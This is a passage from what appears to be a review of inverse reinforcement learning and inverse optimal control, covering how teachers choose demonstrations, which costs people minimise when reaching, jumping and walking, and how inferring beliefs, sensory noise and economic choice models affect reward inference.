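In the tile experiment, extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty, so people could teach and the two groups still earned about the same. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that a teacher should sometimes accept a worse result to teach better. It describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is.

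In their example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Two staples are then worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1.00. But a robot that sees the person make two staples learns only that staples are worth more, so it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it infers that the two are worth the same and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore loses 0.02 on their own items by making one of each, but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

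Making one of each is the better choice when the 51 of each that the person and robot would then make together are worth more than either 92 staples or 92 paperclips. This holds when the value of a paperclip is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Even though the robot expects the person simply to perform well, the person does better by not doing so.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 500 random rewards on a grid. An expert demonstrator went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other squares. A demonstrator who also visited other good areas gave up some reward but gave the robot a better estimate, and the robot then performed better alone. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the demonstrator to be good but not perfect. If the robot expected perfection, many different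 rewards would lead to the same path, so the demonstrator could not show the robot which of them was correct.

### Learners who know that someone is teaching them

Ho, Cushman and colleagues later argue that this kind of demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the actor also means to convey something. A learner with this understanding can learn from what the teacher leaves out. Suppose the teacher shows only that the shopper prefers 2 apples and 1 pear to 1 apple and 2 pears. If an apple were worth more than three pears, a good teacher would have shown the shopper preferring the same bundle to 1 apple and 4 pears. The learner can therefore conclude that an apple is probably worth between one and three pears, although the demonstration alone sets no upper limit.

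Brown and Niekum built a learner that reasons this way. It favours rewards under which the demonstrations would be both optimal and close to the most informative available. On a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned from fewer demonstrations than a standard method. However, their own teaching algorithm supplied the demonstrations, so the teacher was exactly as skilled as the learner assumed. In Cakmak and Lopes's experiment, 35 of the 40 people without guidance did not choose the best lesson. A learner that trusted them to do so would have treated their oversights as deliberate. Brown and Niekum include a setting for how far to trust the teacher. A robot could also try to work this out itself. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) reports that a robot learned a person's reward more accurately when it considered several possible teaching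 strategies.

### Whether people learn what the model predicts

The learners so far have all been algorithms. The case for teaching people this way depends on whether they draw the inferences the teacher's model predicts, and the results of the most direct test were discouraging. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lee, Admoni and Simmons showed people short videos of an agent moving around a grid. In one of the three games, the agent delivered a package and avoided mud if the detour was short enough. Participants knew which features mattered but not their weights. They then had to produce the best path on new grids.

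In the first experiment, 54 people saw two or three demonstrations per game, which carried low, medium or maximum information according to the model. Brown and Niekum's algorithm chose the maximum-information set. People who saw this set got 61% of the test paths right, compared with 65% for medium information and 67% for low. The differences are not significant, and with 18 people in each group the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But the model predicts the opposite order, and people also tended to rate the maximum-information demonstrations as the least informative.

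Lee and colleagues suggest that two or three examples were too few, since people may need repetition that a perfect reasoner would find redundant. Some participants also weren't inferring an objective. One wrote that the main effort was in "memorizing the patterns of each level/stage". Comments about weighing up costs were more common, though the tutorial may have encouraged this by telling everyone that the agent's score depended on particular features.

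A second experiment, with 108 people and five demonstrations per game, had more mixed results. Overall, people did equally well whether the demonstrations went from easy to hard, went from hard to easy, or were all highly informative. On the hardest tests, however, people who saw only highly informative demonstrations got 46% right, compared with 34% for those who went from easy to hard. Presentation mattered at least as much. People got 45% of the hardest tests right when successive demonstrations looked alike and contained no irrelevant obstacles, compared with 31% when they looked different and contained irrelevant obstacles.

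The model was much better at predicting which questions people would find difficult. If only a narrow range of weights produces the right path, a learner needs to know the weights precisely to predict it. Across both experiments, people got 89% of the questions right when the range was wide, 68% when it was medium and 36% when it was narrow. A teacher could use this calculation to choose exam questions, even if it isn't reliable for planning the lesson.

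### Adapting to the learner

One weakness of the model is that it compares each demonstration with paths that depart from it by one action and then continue as well as possible. A person is more likely to compare the demonstration with what they expected to see. Suppose crossing a patch of mud is as bad for a robot as taking three extra steps, and a learner has seen the robot take two extra steps to avoid one. The learner knows that mud is bad but not how bad, and may expect the robot to take four extra steps to avoid another patch. Showing the robot going straight through that patch would then correct a mistake the learner was likely to make.

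*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) presents an algorithm for choosing demonstrations. The algorithm samples reward weights that fit everything the learner has seen so far and works out the path that each would lead the learner to expect. It then shows the demonstration that would rule out the most weights, updates its model of the learner and repeats.

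The researchers tested the new method on 216 people. On hard tests, those taught by the new method got 44% right, compared with 37% for those taught by the earlier one (p = .048). On easy tests they did worse, with 83% against 90% (p = .002), and overall there was no significant difference. Learners taught by the new method also reported more mental effort. The researchers think the first few demonstrations may have been too surprising. The algorithm would not have detected this, because it assumed that each learner had absorbed every demonstration perfectly and did not test whether they had.

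*Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) describes a teacher that checks what the learner can do before choosing a demonstration. The teacher asks the learner to perform, finds the situation in which the learner's expected reward differs most from its own, and demonstrates what to do there. In a driving simulation, the learner could already avoid cars and stones, so the teacher concentrated on grass, pedestrians and a restricted lane. The learner improved much faster than with randomly chosen demonstrations.

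That learner was also an algorithm. The teacher retested it after every five demonstrations, using five drives from each of 40 starting points, or 200 test drives each time. A teacher would have to give a human student far fewer tests, and so would have a rougher idea of what the student knew. In *Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning*, Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues (2023) address the further problem of a class whose members know different things, so that a demonstration one person needs may be redundant for another.

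Adaptive teaching can also go wrong if the learner cannot represent the objective. In another of Kamalaruban and colleagues' simulations, the teacher's objective favoured driving in the restricted lane unless police were present. The learner could only add up separate values for the lane and the police, so it could not learn this rule. The teacher kept returning to the same lesson because the learner did worst on it, and the learner ended up performing worse overall than one given randomly chosen lessons. The problem disappeared when the researchers gave the learner a more flexible reward function.

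A human novice may be in a similar position if they haven't noticed a feature that the expert relies on. Telling the novice about the feature can fail too. *Show or Tell?* describes a teaching game in which teacher and learner did not always perceive the same things. This mismatch harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information.

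## What people minimise when they reach and jump

In the teaching studies, the researchers knew the objective and wanted someone else to learn it. Researchers who study human movement are trying to find the objective in the first place. A hand can reach a cup along countless paths, yet people reach in much the same way. When the hand moves from one point to another in a horizontal plane, it follows a nearly straight line, and its speed rises and falls in a smooth bell-shaped curve. One explanation is that everyone's nervous system minimises the same cost. Since the 1980s researchers have proposed many candidates, including these:

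| Candidate cost | What the person keeps small over the whole movement |
|---|---|
| Hand jerk | How abruptly the hand's acceleration changes |
| Joint jerk | How abruptly the acceleration of the joint angles changes |
| Joint acceleration | How strongly the joints speed up and slow down |
| Torque | The turning forces at the joints |
| Torque change | How quickly those turning forces change |
| Energy | The mechanical work at the joints, counting braking as well as pushing |
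| Effort | The size of the nerve signals that drive the muscles |
| Geodesic | The length of the path in joint angles, with heavier parts of the arm counting for more |
| Endpoint variance | The scatter in where the hand ends up, given that stronger commands to the muscles are noisier |

Ordinary reaches do little to narrow down which of these quantities people minimise. Hand jerk, torque change and endpoint variance are based on quite different ideas about the nervous system, but minimising any one of them would produce nearly straight paths and bell-shaped speed profiles.

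### Reaching for a bar

In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) used a task for which the candidate cost functions predict different movements. Twenty people sat in front of a vertical bar 2.5 metres tall, closed their eyes and touched it with a fingertip in one quick movement. Nobody told them where to touch it, so a cost function had to predict the height at which the finger would land as well as its path. Each person made 20 reaches from each of five starting positions, which gave 2,000 movements in all. Most people kept to a preferred part of the bar, which depended on where the arm started.

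The researchers modelled the arm as two rigid segments moving in a vertical plane. They gave each cost in the table a weight of zero or more, except endpoint variance, which they left out because their model contains no noise. They then used a nested search to fit the weights to each person's average paths from all five starting positions.

For 15 of the 20 people, the search produced a mixture of energy and smooth joint movement. On average, energy made up about 40% of the total quantity minimised, and joint acceleration and joint jerk together made up about 35%. The two people with no weight on energy were those whose landing points varied most, and touching the bar at arbitrary heights wastes energy. The method therefore detected a real difference in behaviour, even though it used only each person's average paths.

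Berret and colleagues then compared each single cost with a fixed mixture of energy and joint acceleration. Joint acceleration alone predicted the landing height best, with an average error of about 5 centimetres, compared with 8 for the mixture, 11 for energy and 23 for effort. But from two of the starting positions, it predicted that the finger's path would bow strongly downwards, while people's paths were straight or bowed slightly upwards. Energy predicted too much upward bow. The mixture's predictions fell between the two and matched the paths well.

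This result is less impressive than it looks, because when two costs err in opposite directions, some mixture of them will usually be about right. The researchers also chose the ratio of the two costs using the same movements they used to compare the models, whereas a single cost has no ratio to adjust. Still, they were constrained to one ratio for all 20 people and all five starting positions.

The percentages are also easy to misread, because a cost can make up a large share of the total and still have little influence on the movement. Suppose one path has an energy cost of 40 and a joint-acceleration cost of 35, and another has costs of 41 and 60. Energy makes up more than half the cost of the first path, but a person would choose that path mainly for its lower joint acceleration. Berret and colleagues have better evidence that energy matters, because no mixture of their other costs could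 produce the upward bow.

The mixture of costs people minimise may vary from reach to reach. In *An Inverse Optimal Control Approach to Explain Human Arm Reaching Control*, Oguz, Zhou and colleagues (2018) recorded 15 people making 81 kinds of reach in three dimensions. They also found that mixtures explained the reaches better than single costs, but the best mixture changed with the arm's posture at the start and end. They suggest that a higher level of control in the nervous system adjusts the mixture. Alternatively, the true cost may be missing from the list of candidate costs, and different mixtures may approximate it in different postures.

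### Priorities that change during a jump

A person's priorities probably change during a jump, since the jumper has to push off, position the legs and absorb the landing. Westermann, Lin and Kulić (2020), in *Inverse optimal control with time-varying objectives*, asked 22 people to jump from a standing start onto a foam mat. The mat lay at 55%, 70% or 85% of the person's longest jump, and each person jumped 12 times to each distance. The analysis covers 21 people because the cameras lost track of the first participant too often.

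To find the weights, Westermann and colleagues solved the optimality equations directly instead of running a nested search. They did this in windows of 0.2 seconds, each starting 0.05 seconds after the previous one. Each moment of the jump falls into several windows, so they averaged its weights over them. They started with 40 candidate costs and kept 17 after the others received weights of zero in early tests.

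The weights followed a similar pattern in most jumps. Around takeoff, the largest were on the height of the body's centre of mass and on its forward speed relative to the toes. In flight, the largest weight was on the forward speed of the toes. Just before landing, the weight shifted to the toes' vertical speed or to the body's kinetic energy, and after landing it returned to the height of the centre of mass. In longer jumps, height had less weight and forward speed had more.

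These weights are hard to treat as a list of aims. The method minimises every cost, so a large weight on height should mean that the jumper is trying to stay low. Westermann and colleagues instead take it as a sign that people jump in a higher arc towards nearer targets. The weights also depend on how the analyst puts costs with different units on a common scale. The researchers scaled each cost by its range during flight. When they used its range during the takeoff, the landing or the whole jump instead, a single cost usually dominated.

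The differences between successful and failed jumps were modest. Compared with jumps that landed in the middle of the mat, jumps that went too far had a lower weight on height at takeoff (p = .03), and jumps that fell short had a lower weight on the toes' vertical speed at landing (p = .05). Neither weight differed significantly for the other kind of failed jump. With several weights, phases and distances to compare, a few results near .05 would not be surprising by chance alone.

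Eight jumpers were classed as experts based on their success in the experiment, though only three had practised jumping to a target before. The weight they gave to height during landing differed only marginally from the novices' (p = .10). The groups differed more clearly on a simpler measure, how much the velocity of the centre of mass at landing varied from jump to jump (p = .02). The researchers also saw in the recordings that experts were better at correcting a poor takeoff by extending or folding their legs before landing.

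The weights may be more useful for describing style. A clustering algorithm sorted the jumps into four groups by their weights alone, and most people's jumps fell mainly into a single group. After watching the videos, the researchers named the groups controlled, stiff-legged, explosive and hesitant. The groups did not correspond to success, so there seem to be several good ways to jump. Westermann and colleagues also report that the weights differ significantly between groups, but this is not further evidence for the groups, because the algorithm formed them from those weights.

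A coach could use such a description to give a stiff-legged jumper different advice from a hesitant one, and a physiotherapist could follow how a patient's weights change during recovery. Westermann and colleagues mention sports training and rehabilitation as reasons for their work, but they did not coach anyone or study patients. They conclude that prioritising the height of the centre of mass more leads to a higher success rate. Their data show at most a correlation, so a coach has no reason yet to train people towards the experts' weights.

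### The same reaches, a different answer

Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the reaches of 15 people using seven candidate costs whose weights could change during the movement. Joint acceleration dominated, especially at the start and end of the reach, while torque change made a smaller contribution in the middle. Energy, the largest component of Berret and colleagues' mixture of costs, mattered little.

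The new weights also fitted better. When fitted separately for each person and starting position, they predicted joint angles with an average error of 9.6 degrees, compared with 15.4 degrees for the 2011 weights. Mehrdad and colleagues then fitted a single set of changing weights for everyone and every starting position, and report an error of 11.2 degrees, a reduction of 28%. However, their listed errors for the five starting positions average 12.5 degrees, a reduction of about 20%. The 11.2 may be a copying mistake, because it is also the overall error reported for a different version of the model.

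Some of the improvement comes from the new model's flexibility, since it has a new set of seven weights for every two samples of the recording. At the original experiment's rate of 100 samples a second, a 0.7-second reach would have about 245 weights, compared with eight in the old model. The researchers fitted the weights to a small fraction of the recordings and compared the predictions with all of them, so the model did more than memorise particular movements. But they did not test the shared weights on new people. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the older weights, because Berret and colleagues fitted them to the path of the fingertip, while Mehrdad and colleagues measured errors in joint angles.

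Mehrdad and colleagues argue that when errors are as large as those of the 2011 model, many mixtures fit about equally badly, so the data cannot show that energy matters. This is a good argument, but it also applies to their own result, since other mixtures could still fit about as well with an error of 10 or 12 degrees. The safest conclusion from these recordings is that smooth joint movement plays an important role, as both analyses found. *The reserve of joint torque determines movement coordination*, a 2021 study of reaching with a weight in the hand, notes that researchers still disagree on which ingredients belong in the cost function.

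### Whether the list of costs is good enough

Any inverse method that mixes candidate costs will return some weights, even if none of the candidates is relevant to the movement. *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* (Bečanović, Miller and colleagues, 2022) proposes checking the candidates by measuring the distance from the recorded behaviour to the nearest behaviour that some mixture of them would make optimal. If that distance is large, no choice of weights will closely reproduce the recorded behaviour.

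For example, suppose one cost grows with the square of the distance from a height of 0 centimetres on the bar, and another with the square of the distance from 30 centimetres. The height that minimises a mixture of the two is a weighted average of 0 and 30, so it always lies between them. If a person touches the bar at 45 centimetres, the closest prediction is 15 centimetres away, and the analyst should reject this list of costs.

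A longer list of costs makes a good fit easier to get but harder to interpret. If we add a third cost of the same kind, with a favourite height of 60 centimetres, mixtures can produce any height from 0 to 60, and the touch at 45 fits perfectly. This fit is weak evidence for the third cost, because any cost with a favourite height of 45 or more would have allowed the same fit. The weights also become ambiguous. A touch at 30 centimetres fits a person who cares only about the second cost, but it fits equally well a person who ignores that cost and gives equal weight to the other two.

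The check can therefore rule out a list of costs, but passing it doesn't show that people use any particular cost on the list. Berret and colleagues warned that a theory in which the nervous system may combine any costs, depending on the task, could explain almost every result and might be impossible to refute.

In one of Bečanović and colleagues' examples, the best mixture of cost functions came within 4.09 units of the data on average. A fast method that checks the optimality equations, as Westermann and colleagues' does, chose weights whose optimal behaviour was 6.98 units away. Such a method can therefore miss the best available mixture when the list of cost functions is wrong. The examples are small and artificial, and the researchers say more complex mechanical systems will need an extended version of the check.

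### Habits that survive a change in the body

All these studies assume that people's movements are close to optimal for some cost. De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll point out in *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal* (2012) that the same recordings cannot also test that assumption. Testing it requires changing the body so that a different movement becomes optimal, then seeing whether people switch to it.

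In their experiments, people pushed with one wrist to move a cursor to 16 targets arranged in a circle. Electrodes recorded the activity of five muscles, and a computer used that activity to calculate how hard the wrist was pushing and in which direction. Once the calculated force closely matched the real force, the researchers let the calculated force control the cursor. They could then change how a muscle's activity moved the cursor without changing the muscle itself.

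The researchers first "cut" one muscle, so that using it no longer moved the cursor. People trying to save energy should gradually have stopped using it, but its activity rose to 2.87 times its earlier level in the six people tested and did not fall over 768 trials, or about an hour and a half. People had learned to reach the targets by pushing harder and in different directions. The cut muscle normally helps with those pushes, so it stayed active as part of the old pattern.

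The second experiment made one muscle's effect on the cursor noisy. A person who wanted to reduce endpoint variance should have relied more on the neighbouring muscles. The noisy muscle's activity did not change significantly, and its neighbours' activity rose by no more than about 3%.

The cursor may have given people information that conflicted with what they felt in their wrists, so the researchers weakened a real muscle by stretching it while electrical pulses made it contract. A model that minimised the sum of squared muscle activity predicted that people would use the weakened muscle 1.17 times as much as before, but they used it 1.80 times as much. Scaling up each person's old pattern explained 87% of the variation in muscle activity after the damage, while the changes the model predicted explained 6%.

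Another reply is that the nervous system cannot control each muscle separately, so it optimises over groups of muscles that work together. *Effort minimization and synergistic muscle recruitment for three-dimensional force generation* (2013) gives this some support, reporting that minimising the effort of muscle groups predicted muscle activity in the arm better than minimising the effort of individual muscles. De Rugy and colleagues tested the idea by making the cursor respond as if the forearm were palm up when it was palm down. People can produce suitable muscle patterns, because they already use them when the palm is up, but all five participants stayed closer to their palm-down patterns.

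Optimal control theorists can also argue that two hours is too short to undo lifelong habits. De Rugy and colleagues answer that people learned to hit the targets in that time, so a theory of optimal control has to explain why they did not learn to hit them efficiently.

### Walkers who did change

*Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking* (Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues, 2015) provides the best opposing evidence. Participants walked on a treadmill wearing motorised braces that resisted knee movement. On one day, the resistance grew as people took more steps per minute, so walking with slower steps used the least energy. On another day, the researchers reversed this relationship between step rate and resistance.

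For the first 12 minutes, people kept their usual step rate. The researchers then had them try a wide range of rates for 15 minutes, partly by following a metronome. When people could choose again, they moved towards the new optimum. They eventually stepped 5.7% slower in one condition, which saved 8.1% of their energy, and 6.9% faster in the other, which saved 4.0%. Different step rates would have reduced the resistance of the braces further, so people were not simply avoiding it. Abram, Selinger and Donelan (2019) studied the width of people's steps and also concluded that saving energy is a major objective.

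Like de Rugy and colleagues' participants, the walkers kept their old habit. They changed it only after someone made them try alternatives. A larger reward for changing may not be enough. Simha, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the gradient of energetic cost does not initiate adaptation*, found that walkers did not begin to adapt just because energy use changed more steeply with their gait. The participants in the wrist experiments practised hundreds of movements, but nobody guided them through different ways of sharing the work between muscles. An experiment that did so would help to settle whether they could not optimise or had not found a better pattern. Finding one is also harder for them, because they must adjust five muscles across 16 directions, whereas a walker can adjust a single step rate.

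People can also be slow to give up new habits. When Selinger and colleagues switched off the resistance, people kept their new step rate for minutes, although their old one once again used the least energy. They seem to search for a good way to move when something prompts them to, then repeat it without checking whether it is still the best.

If so, an inferred cost describes the conditions in which a person learned to move, and it may fail to predict their movement when those conditions change. *Optimization of energy and time predicts dynamic speeds for human walking* presents a model that minimises a combination of energy and time. Its reviewers raised a related objection to a claim that people "dynamically optimize" the two, because the researchers had not varied the costs independently. The distinction matters most in rehabilitation, where a therapist wants to predict how someone will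 move after an injury. The optimal model's prediction for de Rugy and colleagues' weakened muscle was far too low.

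## Telling aims from beliefs in balancing and steering

De Rugy and colleagues tested whether people's movements were optimal by changing how their muscles worked. Researchers can also test the inverse method itself by assigning an objective and trying to recover it from the resulting movements. This is routine with simulated agents but rare with people. Sadeghi, Sharif Razavian and colleagues (2024) ran this test with people in *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, then used the same method on two monkeys, whom nobody could instruct or question.

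### Two ways to balance a cursor

The task was to keep an unstable cursor on a screen for six seconds by moving one hand left or right. The cursor obeyed the rule

cursor velocity = λ × (cursor position + hand position),

with both positions measured from the centre. The cursor stands still only if the hand is exactly as far to one side as the cursor is to the other. If the hand stays in the centre, any displacement of the cursor grows about twentyfold every second at λ = 3. The researchers made the task harder by raising λ in steps.

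A player can succeed by keeping the cursor near the centre, which Sadeghi and colleagues call position control, or by keeping it slow wherever it is, which they call velocity control. They simulated each objective with a player that minimised a quadratic cost with a large weight on either the cursor's position or its velocity. The two objectives led to similar success rates, so a player's score was not enough to tell which one the player had. The movements differed in the ways listed below.

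| Sign | Position control | Velocity control | p-value in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the hand responds to the cursor | Longer | Shorter | .004 |
| Size of hand movements relative to cursor movements | Larger | Smaller | <.001 |
| Correlation between the cursor's average position and average velocity | Weak | Strong | .002 |
| Rise in cursor speed with distance from the centre, across trials | Steep | Shallow | <.001 |

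The correlation arises because a player who only slows the cursor lets it drift, and a cursor that drifts right spends most of the trial on that side.

The p-values come from 12 students. The researchers told six of them to keep the cursor at the centre at all times, and the other six to keep it still anywhere on the screen. The two groups differed in all four ways, as the simulations had predicted. The researchers told six more students only to try not to fail.

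Sadeghi and colleagues then used only simulated trials to train a classifier, which classified individual trials by the cursor's typical distance from the centre and typical speed. On new simulated trials, it misclassified position control as velocity control 6.2% of the time and velocity control as position control 5.5% of the time. When they averaged its outputs over each instructed student's trials, it identified the right objective for all 12 students.

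Some students without a specific instruction favoured keeping the cursor near the centre, and others favoured keeping it slow. The monkeys also differed, with Monkey I seeming to prefer velocity control and Monkey J position control.

This is much better evidence than a good fit, because the researchers knew what they had asked the students to do. But the classifier can only identify two objectives, and it left many real trials unclassified. The players may have mixed the two objectives or switched between them, and a player with a third objective could still get one of the two labels. For the monkeys, we also have to assume that the signs mean the same as in people. The two species responded to increasing difficulty in similar ways, which gives this assumption some support.

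Starting the cursor away from the centre could make the objectives easier to separate in future experiments. In simulations, this made the difference clearer because only a player who cares about position has much reason to bring the cursor back. The researchers have not yet tried this with people or monkeys.

They also checked whether differences in ability could produce the same signs. Changing the simulated player's motor noise, reaction delay or cost of effort did not reproduce the differences between the two objectives. However, the simulated player always knew how the cursor worked, which may not be true of a real player.

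### How a false belief can look like a preference

The lane-keeping driver from the start of the report shows how much a false belief can matter. A driver who corrects a fraction k of the error at each step has a ratio of error weight to effort weight of q/r = k²/(1 − k), provided that the driver knows how the car responds to steering. Suppose instead that the driver believes each correction moves the car b times as far as it really does. The driver then expects to remove a fraction bk of the error, and the same derivation gives

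q/r = k²/(1 − bk).

Suppose the recordings show a driver correcting 45% of the error each time. An observer who assumes the driver's beliefs are correct sets b = 1 and gets a ratio of 0.37. If the driver actually believes the steering is twice as strong as it is, then b = 2 and the ratio is 2.0. This driver cares more than five times as much about staying in the centre as the observer thinks, and makes small corrections only because they seem sufficient.

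The steering alone cannot settle the matter, because it gives only one number, k, for two unknowns. Any positive b below 2.2 fits the recordings, with ratios from about 0.2 upwards. Teaching the driver how the car responds would help. A driver with a ratio of 2.0 would then start to correct 73% of the error, whereas a driver with a ratio of 0.37, whose belief was already right, would stay at 45%.

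A driver who expects to remove 90% of the error but removes only 45% would probably notice the difference. False beliefs of this size are more likely to last when feedback is poor or the task is unfamiliar, as tasks often are for laboratory animals.

### Inferring beliefs together with costs

Inverse rational control infers both what an agent wants and what it believes. It assumes that the agent does what is best given its beliefs about the task, which may be wrong. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) tested the method on a simulated animal looking for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears inside each box at random, and a coloured light gives an unreliable hint about whether any is there. The animal can rest, walk between the boxes or press a button to open one. Food adds 1 to the animal's reward, pressing the button subtracts 0.3, and each of the two steps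 between the boxes subtracts 0.2.

The animal had false beliefs about the boxes. In one, food appeared with a probability of 0.15 per time step and disappeared with a probability of 0.05, but the animal believed these probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose it has just emptied this box and, for simplicity, ignores the light and thinks only about its next action. Two steps later, the real chance of food is 27%, which is too low to justify a cost of 0.3, but the animal puts the chance at 34% and presses the button. An observer who assumes the animal knows the real chance would conclude that pressing the button costs it less than 0.27.

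To avoid this mistake, Wu and colleagues start with a guess at the animal's costs and assumptions, and use it to work out what the animal probably believed at each moment, given the lights it saw and what it did. They then adjust the costs and assumptions to make its recorded actions more likely, and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing.

After 5,000 time steps, the estimates were close to the true values. The estimated animal apparently expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the original did, but its higher cost for pressing the button kept it from pressing too often. In simulation, it chose its actions about as often as the original and waited about as long between presses. An error about beliefs can therefore partly cancel an error about costs, even when the model is right.

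This version of the method requires the observer to know what the animal saw. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues dropped that requirement and moved from a few separate actions to continuous steering. In their task, a target called a firefly flashes briefly on the ground in a virtual world. The agent has to steer to that spot and stop close enough to earn a reward. The ground has no landmarks, so the agent can judge how far it has gone only from how the ground's texture streams past.

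An agent that often stops short of its target might find the last stretch too much effort, or might misjudge its own speed. If the target is 5 metres away and the agent thinks it is moving 25% faster than it is, it will stop after 4 metres because it believes it has arrived.

To consider many such possibilities, Kwon and colleagues trained neural networks on a range of versions of the task at once. The networks take the agent's assumed dynamics, noise and reward as inputs and produce a good action for any combination of them, so the researchers can test a new guess without solving the forward problem again. Since they cannot see what the agent saw, they generate many sequences of observations it might have had and look for the dynamics, noise and reward that make its recorded steering most likely on average.

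The estimates closely matched the true values, but all the agents were simulated. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers acknowledge that inferring both rewards and assumed dynamics is generally an ill-posed problem unless the model is sufficiently constrained. They also note that a good fit to a real animal's behaviour would not show that the animal's strategy belongs to the family of models they considered.

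### Noise in the senses and muscles

Even a person with accurate beliefs about a task has imprecise senses and muscles. Stronger commands to the muscles are noisier, and people judge large quantities less precisely than small ones. A person may therefore move slowly because effort is unpleasant or because fast movements would miss the target. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) infers such a person's objectives, taking the noise levels as known from other research.

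The method separates the person's estimation problem from the experimenter's. The person uses noisy senses to estimate where the hand is and acts on that estimate. The experimenter can see where the hand really is but not where the person thinks it is, so the method maintains a probability distribution over the person's estimate and updates it after every movement.

In simulated reaches, Schultheis and colleagues recovered the costs of effort, final speed and final acceleration with a typical error of 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. The error rose to 1.766 when they left out the noise that grows with the size of the signals, and was still 0.702 when they replaced it with constant noise at the correct average level. If these are natural logarithms, the costs were typically wrong by factors of nearly six and about two, respectively. The analyst therefore needs to know how the noise changes with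 the movement as well as how large it is.

The researchers also applied the method to a monkey's recorded reaches. Simulations with the inferred costs looked much like the real movements, which is encouraging, but nobody knows the monkey's true costs.

In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Schultheis and colleagues went further by estimating the noise levels together with the costs. Their method also handles more complicated dynamics and does not need a record of muscle commands. They compared it with a maximum causal entropy method that does not model imprecise senses. For each of four tasks, they simulated agents with 100 different combinations of costs and noise. The table gives the median error of the estimates as a percentage of the true value.

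| Task | New method | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 11% | 93% |
| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Controlling a pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

Their clearest example concerns an agent in a dark room with one light. The agent has to reach a target away from the light, but it is unsure of its position, and its uncertainty grows with distance from the light. The standard deviation is 10 centimetres at half a metre and 60 centimetres at 3 metres. The agent does best to walk towards the light until it knows where it is, and then walk to the target.

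Someone watching might conclude that the agent likes the light. Straub and colleagues allowed for this possibility by including a cost for being far from the light, which they set to zero for the simulated agent. Their method correctly inferred that the agent went to the light because it could not see well elsewhere. The comparison method inferred a preference for that side of the room, because it had no other way to explain the detour.

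In all these simulations, the researchers analysed the data with the same kind of model that had produced them, or with one they had deliberately made worse. Errors for real people and animals are likely to be larger, because no model of them will be exactly right. Straub and colleagues also warn that solutions become more ambiguous as the number of unknowns grows.

### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

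A small mistake about how people choose can matter as much as a mistake about their senses. Under noisy optimality, the inferred difference in reward between two options is the logarithm of the odds that a person chooses one over the other, so rare choices strongly affect the estimate.

Suppose a driver has a safe route and a dangerous shortcut, and the shortcut is worse by 20 units of reward. The model predicts that the driver will take the shortcut about twice in a billion trips, but the driver gets distracted and takes it by accident once in a thousand trips. An analyst who treats these accidents as choices will infer a difference of only 6.9 units, about a third of the true value, even though the model's prediction was off by only a tenth of a percentage point.

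Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small but carefully constructed bias in behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also found conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of human choice. This gives researchers a reason to keep improving their models, though they first have to know whether the conditions hold.

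### The same problem in economics

Economists have been inferring preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review published in August, show that the two fields arrived at nearly the same mathematics. In the standard economic model, a person's reward for an action has a part that the economist can model and a private part that only the person sees. A driver might stop at a shop because of a sudden headache, for example. If the private parts follow a particular bell-like distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, then

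probability of an action = exp(Q/σ) / (sum of exp(Q/σ) over all actions),

where Q is the value of taking the action and then choosing well, and σ is the scale of the private influences. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses the same formula, but its users usually interpret it differently. For the economist, every choice is the best one given something that the observer cannot see. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent chooses partly at random. The same record of choices fits both accounts, so it cannot show whether an unusual choice was a mistake.

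Rawat and Rust count knowns and unknowns to show why beliefs make the problem much harder. With 10 states and 4 actions, a complete record of behaviour gives 30 independent probabilities. The unknowns include 40 rewards and, if the person may be wrong about the world, 360 probabilities for what the person expects to happen.

Economists usually avoid having to estimate people's beliefs by assuming rational expectations, which means that those beliefs match the real probabilities. Methods that learn a reward directly from recorded transitions, without a separate model of the world, implicitly make the same assumption. To identify the rewards, economists often also assume that they know the reward for one action in every state. For example, in a study of people reading serialised fiction, Lee and colleagues (2026) set the reward for giving up the story at zero.

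Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. In their extreme example, the reward is the logarithm of how often the person takes each action. This reward always reproduces the recorded behaviour, but it only restates that behaviour.

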